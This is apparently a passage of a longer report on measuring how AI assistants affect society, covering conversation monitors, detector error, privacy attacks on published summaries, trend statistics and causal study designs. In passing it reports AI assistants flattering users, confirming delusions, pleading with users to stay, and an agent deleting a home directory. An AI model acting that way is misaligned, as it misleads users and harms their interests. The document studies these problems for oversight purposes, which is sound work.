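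The detector averaged a precision of 0.86 (the share of flagged cases that are real) and a recall of 0.76 (the share of real cases that it flags) across the eight behaviours, on responses that a person had labelled. At those rates, it would find 760 of 1,000 real cases, miss 240 and raise about 124 false alarms. Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, where the behaviours are rarer than in the test.

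On WildChat, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of responses, while the large model alone flagged only 0.4%. This is puzzling because the detector keeps only the cases that the large model confirms, so it should flag no more than the large model does. The model's votes vary somewhat between runs, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, so the WildChat rates deserve little weight.

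Akpinar and colleagues want to add up flags over time rather than treat a single flag as evidence of harm. A monitor could then distinguish between a chatbot that makes one affectionate remark and one that begs a user every evening to stay. As a first test, they examined 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. After the AI displayed one of the behaviours, its next response was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average response to display the same behaviour.

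That result supports looking at whole conversations, though it doesn't prove that one risky response leads to another. The flags would cluster the same way if some conversations had emotional claims throughout and others had none. Nobody has yet established which patterns predict harm to users.

None of the eight behaviours involves false claims about public affairs, so the detector would miss an assistant that misinformed voters in a neutral tone. But the same two-stage design could check for wrong answers about how to vote, provided someone supplied the correct answers.

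### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI published comparable figures for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this comes to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

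These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which are shares of conversations. Someone with fifty conversations in a week has fifty chances to be counted. OpenAI also expects its estimates to change as it revises its definitions, which would make trends hard to interpret. Even clinicians who judged the same ChatGPT responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each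 message received one response, the estimate would allow for almost 250,000 biased responses a day.

Other data describes what people use ChatGPT for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) automatically classified a representative sample of conversations, and OpenAI now publishes recurring figures on adoption and use through OpenAI Signals. Such data can help estimate exposure, such as how many people ask about health, but it doesn't show whether they got good answers.

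### What conversation data misses

Sharma and colleagues rated every conversation separately, although a slow change in someone's beliefs would take place across many of them. If a user asked about vaccines once a week and always got a slightly slanted answer, a year of conversations would produce 52 mild ratings and no severe one. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges. Following each user over time would help, but it would also make people easier to identify. Anthropic wrote its privacy rules for outside research on the assumption that every study uses a new random sample, and says it would have to reconsider them if it allowed longitudinal studies.

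A company also sees only the conversations a person has with its own AI. Someone might ask Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini about the same election and get the same wrong answer from all three. Each company would record one error, and none would know that the user had received what looked like independent confirmation.

Some conversations never reach a monitor. A person or government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send the developer any record of its use. The study by Sharma and colleagues also covered only consumer conversations, so it excluded Anthropic's business customers and the products that other companies build on Claude. If a benefits office used Claude to advise claimants, its conversations would not be among the 1.5 million studied.

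Companies also rarely see what people do after a conversation. Researchers can learn some of this by combining conversation data with surveys and experiments. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes one such project, which included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people.

The hardest harms to detect come from outputs that are individually harmless. Clio caught the spam operation because many accounts made similar requests that served a forbidden purpose. But if 10,000 people used Claude to write honest comments about a pesticide rule, their conversations would look like ordinary use, even if the agency could no longer tell which commenters knew the subject.

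Monitoring that checks answers one at a time can miss belief homogenization, the narrowing of public debate. If everyone who asks why rents are high gets the same three correct causes, a classifier that rates each answer for accuracy will find nothing wrong. A better monitor would compare answers with one another, for example by counting how many different causes appear in 10,000 of them. It still would not show whether people heard about the missing causes elsewhere.

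If Clio finds no sign of a harm, that is only weak reassurance. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and is unsuited to rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### Can summaries leak private facts?

One objection to stream-level monitoring is that summaries may be less anonymous than they look. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by hiding invented email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive text in many of 3,000 artificial conversations. Summaries that quoted examples leaked hidden text from 50 of the 52 clusters of conversations that contained any.

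Two simple precautions stopped the leaks. The software published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and it deleted anything that looked like an address, a phone number or one of the planted phrases. The experiment gives a good reason not to quote users, but it provides little evidence about Clio, whose models are instructed to describe conversations without private details.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on a mixture of real conversations and invented medical ones. An attacker who already knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could learn the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Clio's automatic privacy check missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when there were more conversations.

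Anthropic had commissioned a privacy audit from a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users from published summaries and failed. The audit did not test this kind of attack, so the two results are compatible. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Annamalai and colleagues reply that sharing summaries with outside researchers gives more people the opportunity and a motive to try. Their experiment used no real patients and did not involve Anthropic's live system, so it shows a weakness but not that anyone has exploited it.

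Companies could reduce the risk by publishing counts in fixed categories instead of written summaries, or by using methods that put a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the results. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. But stronger protection means publishing less information. Mehta's precautions cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, and a high minimum cluster size could hide a false story spreading only among speakers of a minority language.

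Monitoring could also do harm even if no data leaks. Mehta warns that people who fear seeing their questions in published statistics may stop asking about domestic violence, immigration or misconduct at work. That fear makes a society worse at finding things out, which is one of the abilities monitoring is supposed to protect.

### Who decides what is false?

The other objection is political. A company or government that searches conversations for "false narratives" must first decide which narratives are false, and it may be wrong or have something to hide. One example of severe reality distortion in the study by Sharma and colleagues is an assistant telling a user, "you're right about the government plot". Usually there is no plot, but from 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. A monitor that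 relied on official statements then would have classified a true accusation as a delusion.

Governments are already taking an interest in how AI answers political questions. In July 2025, the Trump administration issued an order demanding "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from AI bought by the US government, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Whoever decides what these reasonable-sounding terms mean gains influence over what millions of people hear. The danger would be greater if a government could also find out who had asked the questions. A company can trace a pattern to individual accounts, as Anthropic does in Clio's safety investigations. Anthropic restricts access to those results, but a change in company policy or in the law could remove that restriction.

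One reply is to monitor how the AI behaves instead of which opinions it expresses. Akpinar and colleagues can detect a promise of unconditional agreement without knowing whether the user is right. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI similarly measures political bias by checking for five behaviours: dismissing a user's view, amplifying it, offering the model's own political opinions, covering an issue one-sidedly, and refusing political questions unnecessarily.

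This approach reduces the need to judge truth but still requires value judgments, such as which perspectives a balanced answer must include. Sharma and colleagues give the best rating on value judgments to an assistant that helps users clarify their own values. Some people may prefer direct advice, though, and the researchers accept that high approval ratings could partly reflect a genuine wish to defer.

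A monitor could also check whether an assistant gives different users consistent answers. If it tells a government supporter that crime has fallen and tells an opponent that crime has risen, over the same period and by the same measure, at least one answer is wrong. The monitor can detect that the assistant is flattering its users without knowing which answer is wrong. However, this check would miss an assistant that gave everyone the same wrong answer.

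Finding that kind of error requires comparing the answers with the facts. This is least dangerous for narrow questions with a public, checkable answer, such as when the polls close. For disputed questions, it would be safer to record how an assistant presents the evidence than to label its users' beliefs true or false. Counting answers also threatens free inquiry less than blocking them does, because outsiders can dispute a published count and still have access to the answers.

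### Outputs, audits and researcher access

A company can measure its own AI's outputs continuously, across far more conversations than people could read, and without analysing users in detail. But it chooses what to count and publish, and outsiders usually can't check the results. Anthropic's willingness to publish unflattering findings makes its results more credible, though other companies may not do the same.

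Independent auditors don't need a company's permission to test its assistant. NewsGuard and the European Broadcasting Union put the same questions to several companies' assistants and checked the answers, so they could find errors that different models share, which no single company can see in its own data. But because auditors choose the questions themselves, they can find out that an assistant gives a wrong answer about postal votes without learning how many people have received it.

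Restricted access lets outside researchers study real conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Each team designed its own questions, which Clio applied to about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but the teams were free to publish conclusions it disliked.

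The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning those that affect other people or are hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. So people may be relying on AI for important work while still supervising most of it. Both findings depend on Claude's own reading of the conversations.

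The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Since the researchers couldn't read the conversations, they tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data, so Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions. Anthropic chose the three teams from groups it already knew. Each study covered only one short period, so none could track changes over years.

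| Method | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI outputs | Counts how often real users receive a type of answer | The company controls the definitions and the data |
| Independent audits | Find errors that several companies' assistants share | Don't reveal how many users are exposed |
| Restricted researcher access | Lets outsiders ask their own questions about real use | Depends on the company's consent and on AI-written labels |

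The methods work best together. An auditor might find that three assistants give the same wrong answer about postal votes. Each company could then count how many of its users received that answer, and outside researchers could check the counts. Someone would still have to ask those users whether they believed it.

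## Why a slow change is hard to measure

A company with the right records can count how many people got a wrong answer about postal votes from its AI assistant last month. It is much harder to tell whether such answers are slowly becoming more common, because the software that detects them and the people who use the assistant are also changing.

A hypothetical monitor can illustrate the difficulty. It searches an assistant's conversations for one harmful pattern, such as the assistant confirming a delusion, which occurs in 1 of every 1,300 conversations. It catches 76% of real cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations without the pattern (its false-positive rate). These numbers are illustrative, but the frequency matches the rate of severe reality distortion potential that Sharma and colleagues found, and the recall matches the average for Akpinar and colleagues' detector.

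### Most flags are false alarms

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent. But suppose the monitor reads 1.3 million conversations:

- The pattern is present in 1,000 of them, and the monitor flags 760 of those.
- The other 1,299,000 are ordinary, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,299.
- That makes 2,059 flags, of which 760, or about 37%, are real cases.

Better recall would hardly help. Even if a monitor caught every real case, only 43% of its flags would be real cases. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise that share to 54%.

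*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where the team measures how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. The team therefore writes its labelling model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

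An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The invented monitor flags 0.1584% of conversations, so the formula gives (0.1584% − 0.1%) / (76% − 0.1%), which is 0.077%, or 1 in 1,300.

Such corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. Adjusting for the model's mistakes, based on human reviews, lowered the estimated share of "uncertain" cases from 17.3% to 5.7%.

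The correction also depends on error rates that are estimates. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same formula and includes this uncertainty in its margins of error. For a rare pattern, the uncertainty can be large. Suppose people check 10,000 ordinary conversations to measure the monitor's false-positive rate. They should find about 10 false alarms, but by chance they could easily find 6 or 14. The corrected rate would be 1 in 770 with 6 false alarms and 1 in 4,100 with 14.

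### How many conversations it takes

If the pattern became 10% more common, a sample of 13,000 conversations would contain about 11 real cases instead of 10, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The number of conversations needed in each period is

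*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate before the change and *p*₂ is the rate after it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ at 1 in 1,300 and *p*₂ 10% higher, *n* is about 2.1 million, even if the monitor makes no errors. A sample of that size contains roughly 1,650 real cases at the old rate and 1,810 at the new one.

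Smaller changes need far larger samples, and detecting a 1% rise would take about 205 million conversations per period. Labelling errors also increase the sample size needed. When the pattern becomes 10% more common, the monitor's flags rise by only 3.7%, because most of them are false alarms. Detecting the 10% rise from flags would take about 7.4 million conversations per period, even if the error rates stayed the same.

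Large providers have far more conversations than that. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration, and at that rate 2.1 million arrive in about half an hour. Analysing 7.4 million conversations would cost less than $4,000 at the price Anthropic reported for Clio.

Low volume is still a problem for small services, and for small groups of users within large ones. A service with 50,000 conversations a week would need 42 weeks to collect 2.1 million. One solution is to sample risky material more heavily and give it less weight in the estimate. At Pinterest, this made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample, so each label provided more information.

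Very large samples create a different difficulty because they can make trivial effects statistically significant (Gan, 2025, *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*). With a month of data at 100 million conversations a day, an analyst with perfect labels could detect a 0.3% change in how common the pattern is. But the monitor's flags would rise by the same amount if its false-positive rate moved from 0.1000% to 0.1002%, so the analyst couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the pattern or the monitor's error rate had changed.

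Dobi and colleagues found that in many of the areas they monitor, daily ups and downs come less from sampling error than from how the model interprets the rules and from changes in what people post about. They write that when labelling is the problem, a larger sample alone doesn't make the measure more convincing.

### When the detector changes

Companies regularly replace the models that label conversations, or change those models' instructions. Suppose one such update raises the hypothetical monitor's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%.

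| What happens | Real cases per 100,000 | Flags per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 77 | 158 |
| The pattern becomes 10% more common | 85 | 164 |
| The false-positive rate rises to 0.11% | 77 | 168 |
| The pattern becomes 10% rarer and the false-positive rate rises to 0.11% | 69 | 163 |

The update adds 10 flags per 100,000 conversations, while a real 10% rise adds only about 6. In the last row, flags increase even though the assistant is doing less harm. The correction formula enlarges the error if the analyst doesn't know about the update. An analyst who kept subtracting the old rate of 0.10% would report that the pattern had become 17% more common when it hadn't changed.

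It is also hard to predict which way an update will move the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer models are stricter judges by having older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote comments specific to each one. That Mistral model could still tell good computer code from bad, so a check on one kind of material may not apply to another.

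The usual safeguard is a frozen test set, a group of examples that people label once and each new version of the detector labels again. Because the examples never change, a change in the results must come from the detector. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this idea to tell whether a product had become worse or the AI judge scoring it had changed. The judge rescored one of 200 fixed answers for every five new ones. When a different Gemini model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the product. The method did much worse with fewer checks. With 50 fixed answers, rescored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the effect of an artificially harsher judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

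Li's judges shifted their average scores by several hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, but the hypothetical monitor's false-positive rate changes by only one ten-thousandth. On a fixed set of 10,000 ordinary conversations, it would make about 10 mistakes before the update and 11 after, a difference nobody would notice.

A test set can also exaggerate a change. In Zhang and Yang's tests, a newer Gemma model looked clearly stricter than an older one on 48 proposals, some of them specially constructed, but the difference was about a third as large on a broader set and could have been due to chance. A frozen test set also can't show whether a detector makes more mistakes when people start talking to the assistant differently. When Akpinar and colleagues checked their detector's flags by hand, 97% were correct in one collection of conversations but only about 76% in another, from a companion chatbot.

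Having people check a random sample of the conversations the monitor flags is more efficient. After the update, the share of real cases among the flags would fall from 37% to 35%, and reviewers could detect that by reading about 7,500 flagged conversations from each period. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, but they look at posts, and people tell assistants things they would never post. Akpinar and colleagues warn that routinely reading users' conversations may be undesirable or impossible, and suggest testing detectors on artificial or public conversations instead. Those conversations may differ too much from the monitored ones to reveal a small change in the error rate.

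Another remedy is to keep a sample of old conversations and run the new detector on both old and new ones, so that the same detector measures both periods. However, good privacy rules often prevent the company from keeping old conversations. The new detector may also make more mistakes on them, for example because an earlier assistant phrased its answers differently.

A company that deletes its data quickly can instead run the old and new detectors side by side for a few weeks and adjust for the difference. But every adjustment is slightly wrong. If each of ten updates added an upward error of 2%, the monitor would show a false rise of 22%.

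### When the users change

The overall rate can also change because people use the assistant for different things. Suppose the pattern occurs in 0.4% of personal conversations, such as those about relationships, and in 0.05% of all others. If 10% of conversations are personal, the overall rate is

0.10 × 0.4% + 0.90 × 0.05% = 0.085%

which is slightly higher than 1 in 1,300. If the personal share grows to 12%, the rate becomes

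0.12 × 0.4% + 0.88 × 0.05% = 0.092%

That is a rise of about 8%, although the rate in each group has not changed. The overall rate could rise even if the assistant became safer for everyone. If both groups' rates fell by 5% as the personal share grew to 12%, the overall rate would still rise by about 3%.

Analysts can remove this effect by standardizing, which means applying each period's rates to the same mix of conversations. Epidemiologists do this when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. With the mix fixed at 10% personal and 90% other, the standardized rate stays at 0.085%.

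Standardizing works only if the analyst has chosen the right groups. If personal conversations shifted from choosing birthday presents to coping with divorce, the rate within that group would rise even if the assistant's behavior hadn't changed. Sharma and colleagues could not rule out such a shift in their feedback data. Narrower groups help, but each one needs a large sample.

A standardized rate can also hide harm. Like harm per exposure, it can stay level while more people encounter the pattern because more of them take personal problems to an assistant. A company should therefore publish the overall rate as well.

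### Alarms that come from looking too often

A company with a working monitor will use it to track many patterns. Suppose it tests 200 of them every month at the 5% level. Even if nothing changed, about ten would trigger an alarm each month, and about five of those would look like increases. Someone who wanted to show that AI was becoming more dangerous, or safer, could almost always find a trend to support the claim.

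Naqvi and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when researchers make many comparisons. The simplest method is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025% for each pattern. The sample needed to detect a 10% rise would then grow from 2.1 million to about 5.5 million conversations, which a large provider can easily collect. Zhang and Yang made a similar correction. The newer Gemma model's apparent strictness was significant at the usual 5% threshold, but not after they corrected for the eleven tests they had run, so they called it only suggestive.

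Testing the same pattern repeatedly also causes false alarms. Li examined what the paper calls the industry's default method, which repeats an ordinary significance test at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

The best protection is to choose the pattern, the groups, the dates and the threshold before looking at the data. The dates matter because an analyst who chose them afterward could sometimes report either a rise or a fall from the same data. In the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues studied, for example, signs that users had actually been misled or regretted something became more common in the summer of 2025 and less common again by the end of the year.

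Nobody can plan a fixed measure for a harm they haven't thought of, so analysts still need to explore the data for surprises. They should then test anything they find on conversations that arrive later, which for a slow change could mean waiting another year or more. A plan is also little use if the company can keep an unwelcome result to itself, so it should publish the plan before it has the results.

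### Adding up small deviations

Pinterest's system alerts staff when a weekly average shifts by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect, which is 5% to 6.5% in the three examples Dobi and colleagues give. This works well for sudden changes, but the baseline moves over time, so growth of 0.5% a week could add up to 30% in a year without triggering an alert.

A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by keeping a running total of small deviations from a fixed target. Auburn University teaches engineers to use these charts mainly to detect gradual shifts, and ISO's international standard *Control charts* covers their use for data ranging from factory measurements to counts of events in health care.

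Suppose the hypothetical monitor reads 1.3 million conversations a week and, for simplicity, labels them perfectly. The baseline is 1,000 real cases a week, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 30. Each week, the chart subtracts 1,000 from the count, subtracts a further allowance of 10 so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and adds the result to a running total. The total can't fall below zero. An alarm sounds when it passes 190.

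| Week | Real cases | Difference from 1,000 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,012 | +12 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,035 | +35 | 27 |
| 3 | 991 | −9 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,048 | +48 | 46 |
| 5 | 1,019 | +19 | 55 |

None of these weeks stands out, but the total is rising. If the pattern had become 2% more common and stayed that way, the chart would take about 18 weeks on average to detect the change. If nothing had changed, it would give a false alarm about once every eight years. Testing each week separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 70 weeks to detect the same rise.

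The designer has to balance speed against false alarms. A common method, described by the statistics software company SAS, is to choose the allowance and the alarm level so that the average wait for an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short when something has.

The chart also needs an accurate target. If the normal level is really 1,010 cases a week, false alarms come about once a year instead of once every eight years. An error of that size is quite likely if the company sets its target from only three months of data.

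More sensitive charts also pick up other changes more readily. If the company charted flags instead of real cases, the update that raised the false-positive rate to 0.11% would add about 130 flags a week and probably set off the alarm within a few weeks. Cumulative sums are also not always the best method. Li tried a close relative, the Page–Hinkley test, on the frozen answers. It rarely gave a false alarm, but it detected the switch to a different Gemini model in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. Li's own method, which treats each new score as a small bet against the idea that nothing has changed, did much better.

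When an alarm goes off at Pinterest, staff relabel the same sample and send the items that most influenced the result to human experts. They don't trust a sudden rise until they have done this, because when violations are rare, labelling errors tend to push the measured rate up. A company monitoring an assistant could do the same, and also check its frozen test set and standardize for the mix of users. If the rise remained after these checks, the company would have good evidence that the pattern had become more common in its conversations, but not that the pattern had changed anything in society.

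## Evidence from society at large, and when to act on it

Researchers have to measure society itself to find out whether voters know less than they used to or whether courts correct fewer mistakes, because even perfect monitoring of AI conversations would not reveal either. Each kind of harm needs a different measure.

| Possible harm | Outside measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief spreads | Repeated surveys with factual questions | More people give the same wrong answer |
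| Institutions lose credibility | Repeated surveys of trust | Confidence falls and stays low |
| Public debate narrows | Diversity of published arguments | Fewer distinct reasons for each position |
| Institutions become overloaded | Court and agency backlogs | New cases outnumber closed ones for years |
| Mistakes last longer | Time from error to correction | Similar errors take longer to fix |
| Assistants mislead many people in the same way | Audits of what assistants say | Several assistants make the same error |

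### What the existing figures can detect

Trust in institutions has one of the longest records. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that in June 2026 an average of 27% of Americans had a lot of confidence in 14 institutions, such as Congress, the police and newspapers, one point above the record low of 2023. The poll covered only 1,001 adults, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). Detecting a one-point fall in confidence in a single institution would take about 30,000 people per survey.

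Low trust is also not always a bad sign, since people should lose confidence in an institution that performs badly. In 2025, Gallup found that a median of 62% of people in autocracies had confidence in their national government, compared with 47% in liberal democracies. Some people in autocracies may have been afraid to answer honestly.

Surveys that repeat the same factual question are rarer. Pollsters have asked Americans for decades whether crime is rising, and in most years a majority has said yes, often while crime was falling. About half said yes in late 2025. The series shows how wrong people could be before chatbots existed, but there is no similar polling record for most of the facts that AI might distort.

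Nobody publishes a regular index of how varied public arguments are, but researchers can build one from online forums. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) does part of this with 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. It scores each comment by whether its vocabulary is more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. For example, Republicans say "death tax" where others say "estate tax". The score captures which side a comment is on but not its reasons, so a forum that went from thirty arguments to three could keep the same score. The data also ends in early 2023.

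Court backlogs are easier to count. In England and Wales, open cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, rose from about 38,000 before the pandemic to nearly 80,000 in late 2025. The rise had little to do with AI. The pandemic closed courtrooms, and afterwards there were too few lawyers and sitting days. We can tell from a backlog that a court is struggling, but we need other evidence to find the cause.

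One source for correction times is the Retraction Watch database, which lists the publication and retraction dates of more than 60,000 withdrawn scientific papers. It leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Any paper from 2025 that is already in the database was retracted quickly, so recent papers will seem to get corrected faster even if journals have become slower. A fair comparison would use the share of each year's papers that journals retracted within, say, two years. Even that share could rise either because papers got worse or because checking got better.

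Audits of assistants are the most direct measure of what AI contributes. In a summer 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, six chatbots on average debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left a narrative unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, a relevant comparison because many people would otherwise search. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The test was only in English, and other researchers have found that models describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese.

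An audit's trend can depend on what counts as failure. NewsGuard (2025) counted only answers that repeated a falsehood when it reported the near-doubling. If refusals also count, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. Many audits also happen only once. The European Broadcasting Union was still looking for ways to repeat its study regularly, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

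### What people complain about on Reddit

Social media can reveal problems that pollsters have not thought to ask about. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, summarized each one and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without being given an existing list of harms.

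User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, followed by errors and invented information (16%) and psychological distress (14%). A post could belong to several categories. Complaints about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, and one user found that an agent had deleted an entire home directory. In another 8,500 posts, users mourned AI companions that companies had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The peaks appeared in the data within days, far sooner than an expert review could have found them.

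The method is much weaker on harm to society. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. The researchers' categories fully covered 13 of the 24 risks in MIT's catalogue, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and people who don't speak English are underrepresented. The search also required a post to mention AI explicitly, so, like incident databases, it misses people who don't know that AI has affected them.

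The totals are rough, too. When the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had flagged, only 70% were about AI harm. They reported that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, but they calculated this from equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, whereas about nine in ten posts in the full collection were unflagged. In the check, apparently one in 50 unflagged posts was relevant. If that rate held across the full collection, the model missed around 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80%.

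Growth over time is even harder to interpret. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then looked at earlier posts in the same forums. Forums chosen for a high share at the end will tend to have had a lower share earlier, so the selection may explain part of the upward trend.

### Why AI's share is hard to isolate

If Americans' trust in institutions fell again next year, it would be wrong to blame AI without more evidence. Gallup's measure of average confidence in institutions has been falling since 1979, mostly in steep drops followed by partial recoveries. Gallup links the declines to recessions, inflation, the Iraq War, clergy abuse scandals and the backlash against COVID-19 policies, among other things. Partisanship now affects the figures too. Republicans were 13 points more confident than Democrats in 2026, and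 that gap tends to reverse when the presidency changes parties.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is not a good solution. In September 2025, 53% of American adults said they never used language models for information about politics, according to Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*. But people who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age, education and interest in politics. They are also exposed to AI through summaries in search results, which Google doesn't let people turn off, and through friends who use chatbots.

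Wang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by comparing Reddit comments from the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with those from the three months after, using the same months a year earlier as a control. Relative to that earlier year, liberal and conservative users both moved further toward their own side, although comments also became less toxic. They calculated that the shift would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

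Their own figures suggest that the apparent effect could result from how they classified authors. On a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), liberal authors moved by only about −0.0001 after the launch and conservative authors by −0.0003, so neither group became noticeably more extreme. The effect appears because both groups moved about 0.003 towards the centre in the control year. The researchers had classified authors by their comments from June to December 2021, which includes the control year's "before" period. People selected for an unusual result tend to be closer to average the next time, just as students picked for one brilliant exam usually do slightly worse in the next, so the control year's move to the centre could have happened without any change in opinion. The researchers tried several other launch dates as a check and found no similar polarization, but it isn't clear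 that this would have exposed the problem.

ChatGPT's launch has also caused problems in labour research. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* reports that researchers warn against treating the launch as a clean natural experiment.

### Designs that can separate cause from coincidence

The most reliable way to isolate AI's effect is to assign its use at random. The UK's AI Security Institute had 2,858 people research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and found that using the chatbot did not make them less well informed. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot based on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide before the November 2024 referendums. Those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Both results count against the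 idea that chatbots generally misinform people, but neither study covers years of everyday use.

Most people willing to join a long trial may already use AI, so researchers can take it away instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some had asked friends or relatives questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. More than four in five participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the effect was not confined to people who treated it as a companion.

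The same method could test whether people's beliefs become more accurate without AI, but keeping participants would be difficult. Even in this short trial, a fifth dropped out, and more left the one-day group than the two-week group. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of a companion app for about a year, kept only 37% of them. At that rate, a year-long trial would need to start with about 5,400 people to finish with 2,000. If the people who left were those AI had affected most, the results could be wrong even in a large trial.

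A trial of individuals also can't detect harm that reaches them through institutions. If 300 people give up AI for a year, the courts will still receive everyone else's AI-written claims. To detect this kind of harm, researchers need to compare whole towns, offices or schools. A staggered rollout does this by introducing a tool in some places before others, ideally in random order, so that the places still waiting show what would have happened without it.

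Outages and government bans let researchers compare how people behave with and without an AI service. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used 21 complete ChatGPT outages during US trading hours to study whether access to ChatGPT makes small investors trade alike, comparing each outage with the same minutes on the previous five trading days. Outages come without warning, so investors can't plan around them, but they are too short to affect anything that takes months. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, which is still short for a change in what a country believes. *Beyond Code* (2025) followed software developers for eight weeks before the ban and four weeks after, because a brief comparison could miss slower effects.

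Researchers can also compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found the same fall in early-career jobs in AI-exposed occupations that others had blamed on AI. Comparing employers showed that those who had adopted AI were not driving the fall, which national figures alone could not have revealed.

### A trial at a benefits agency

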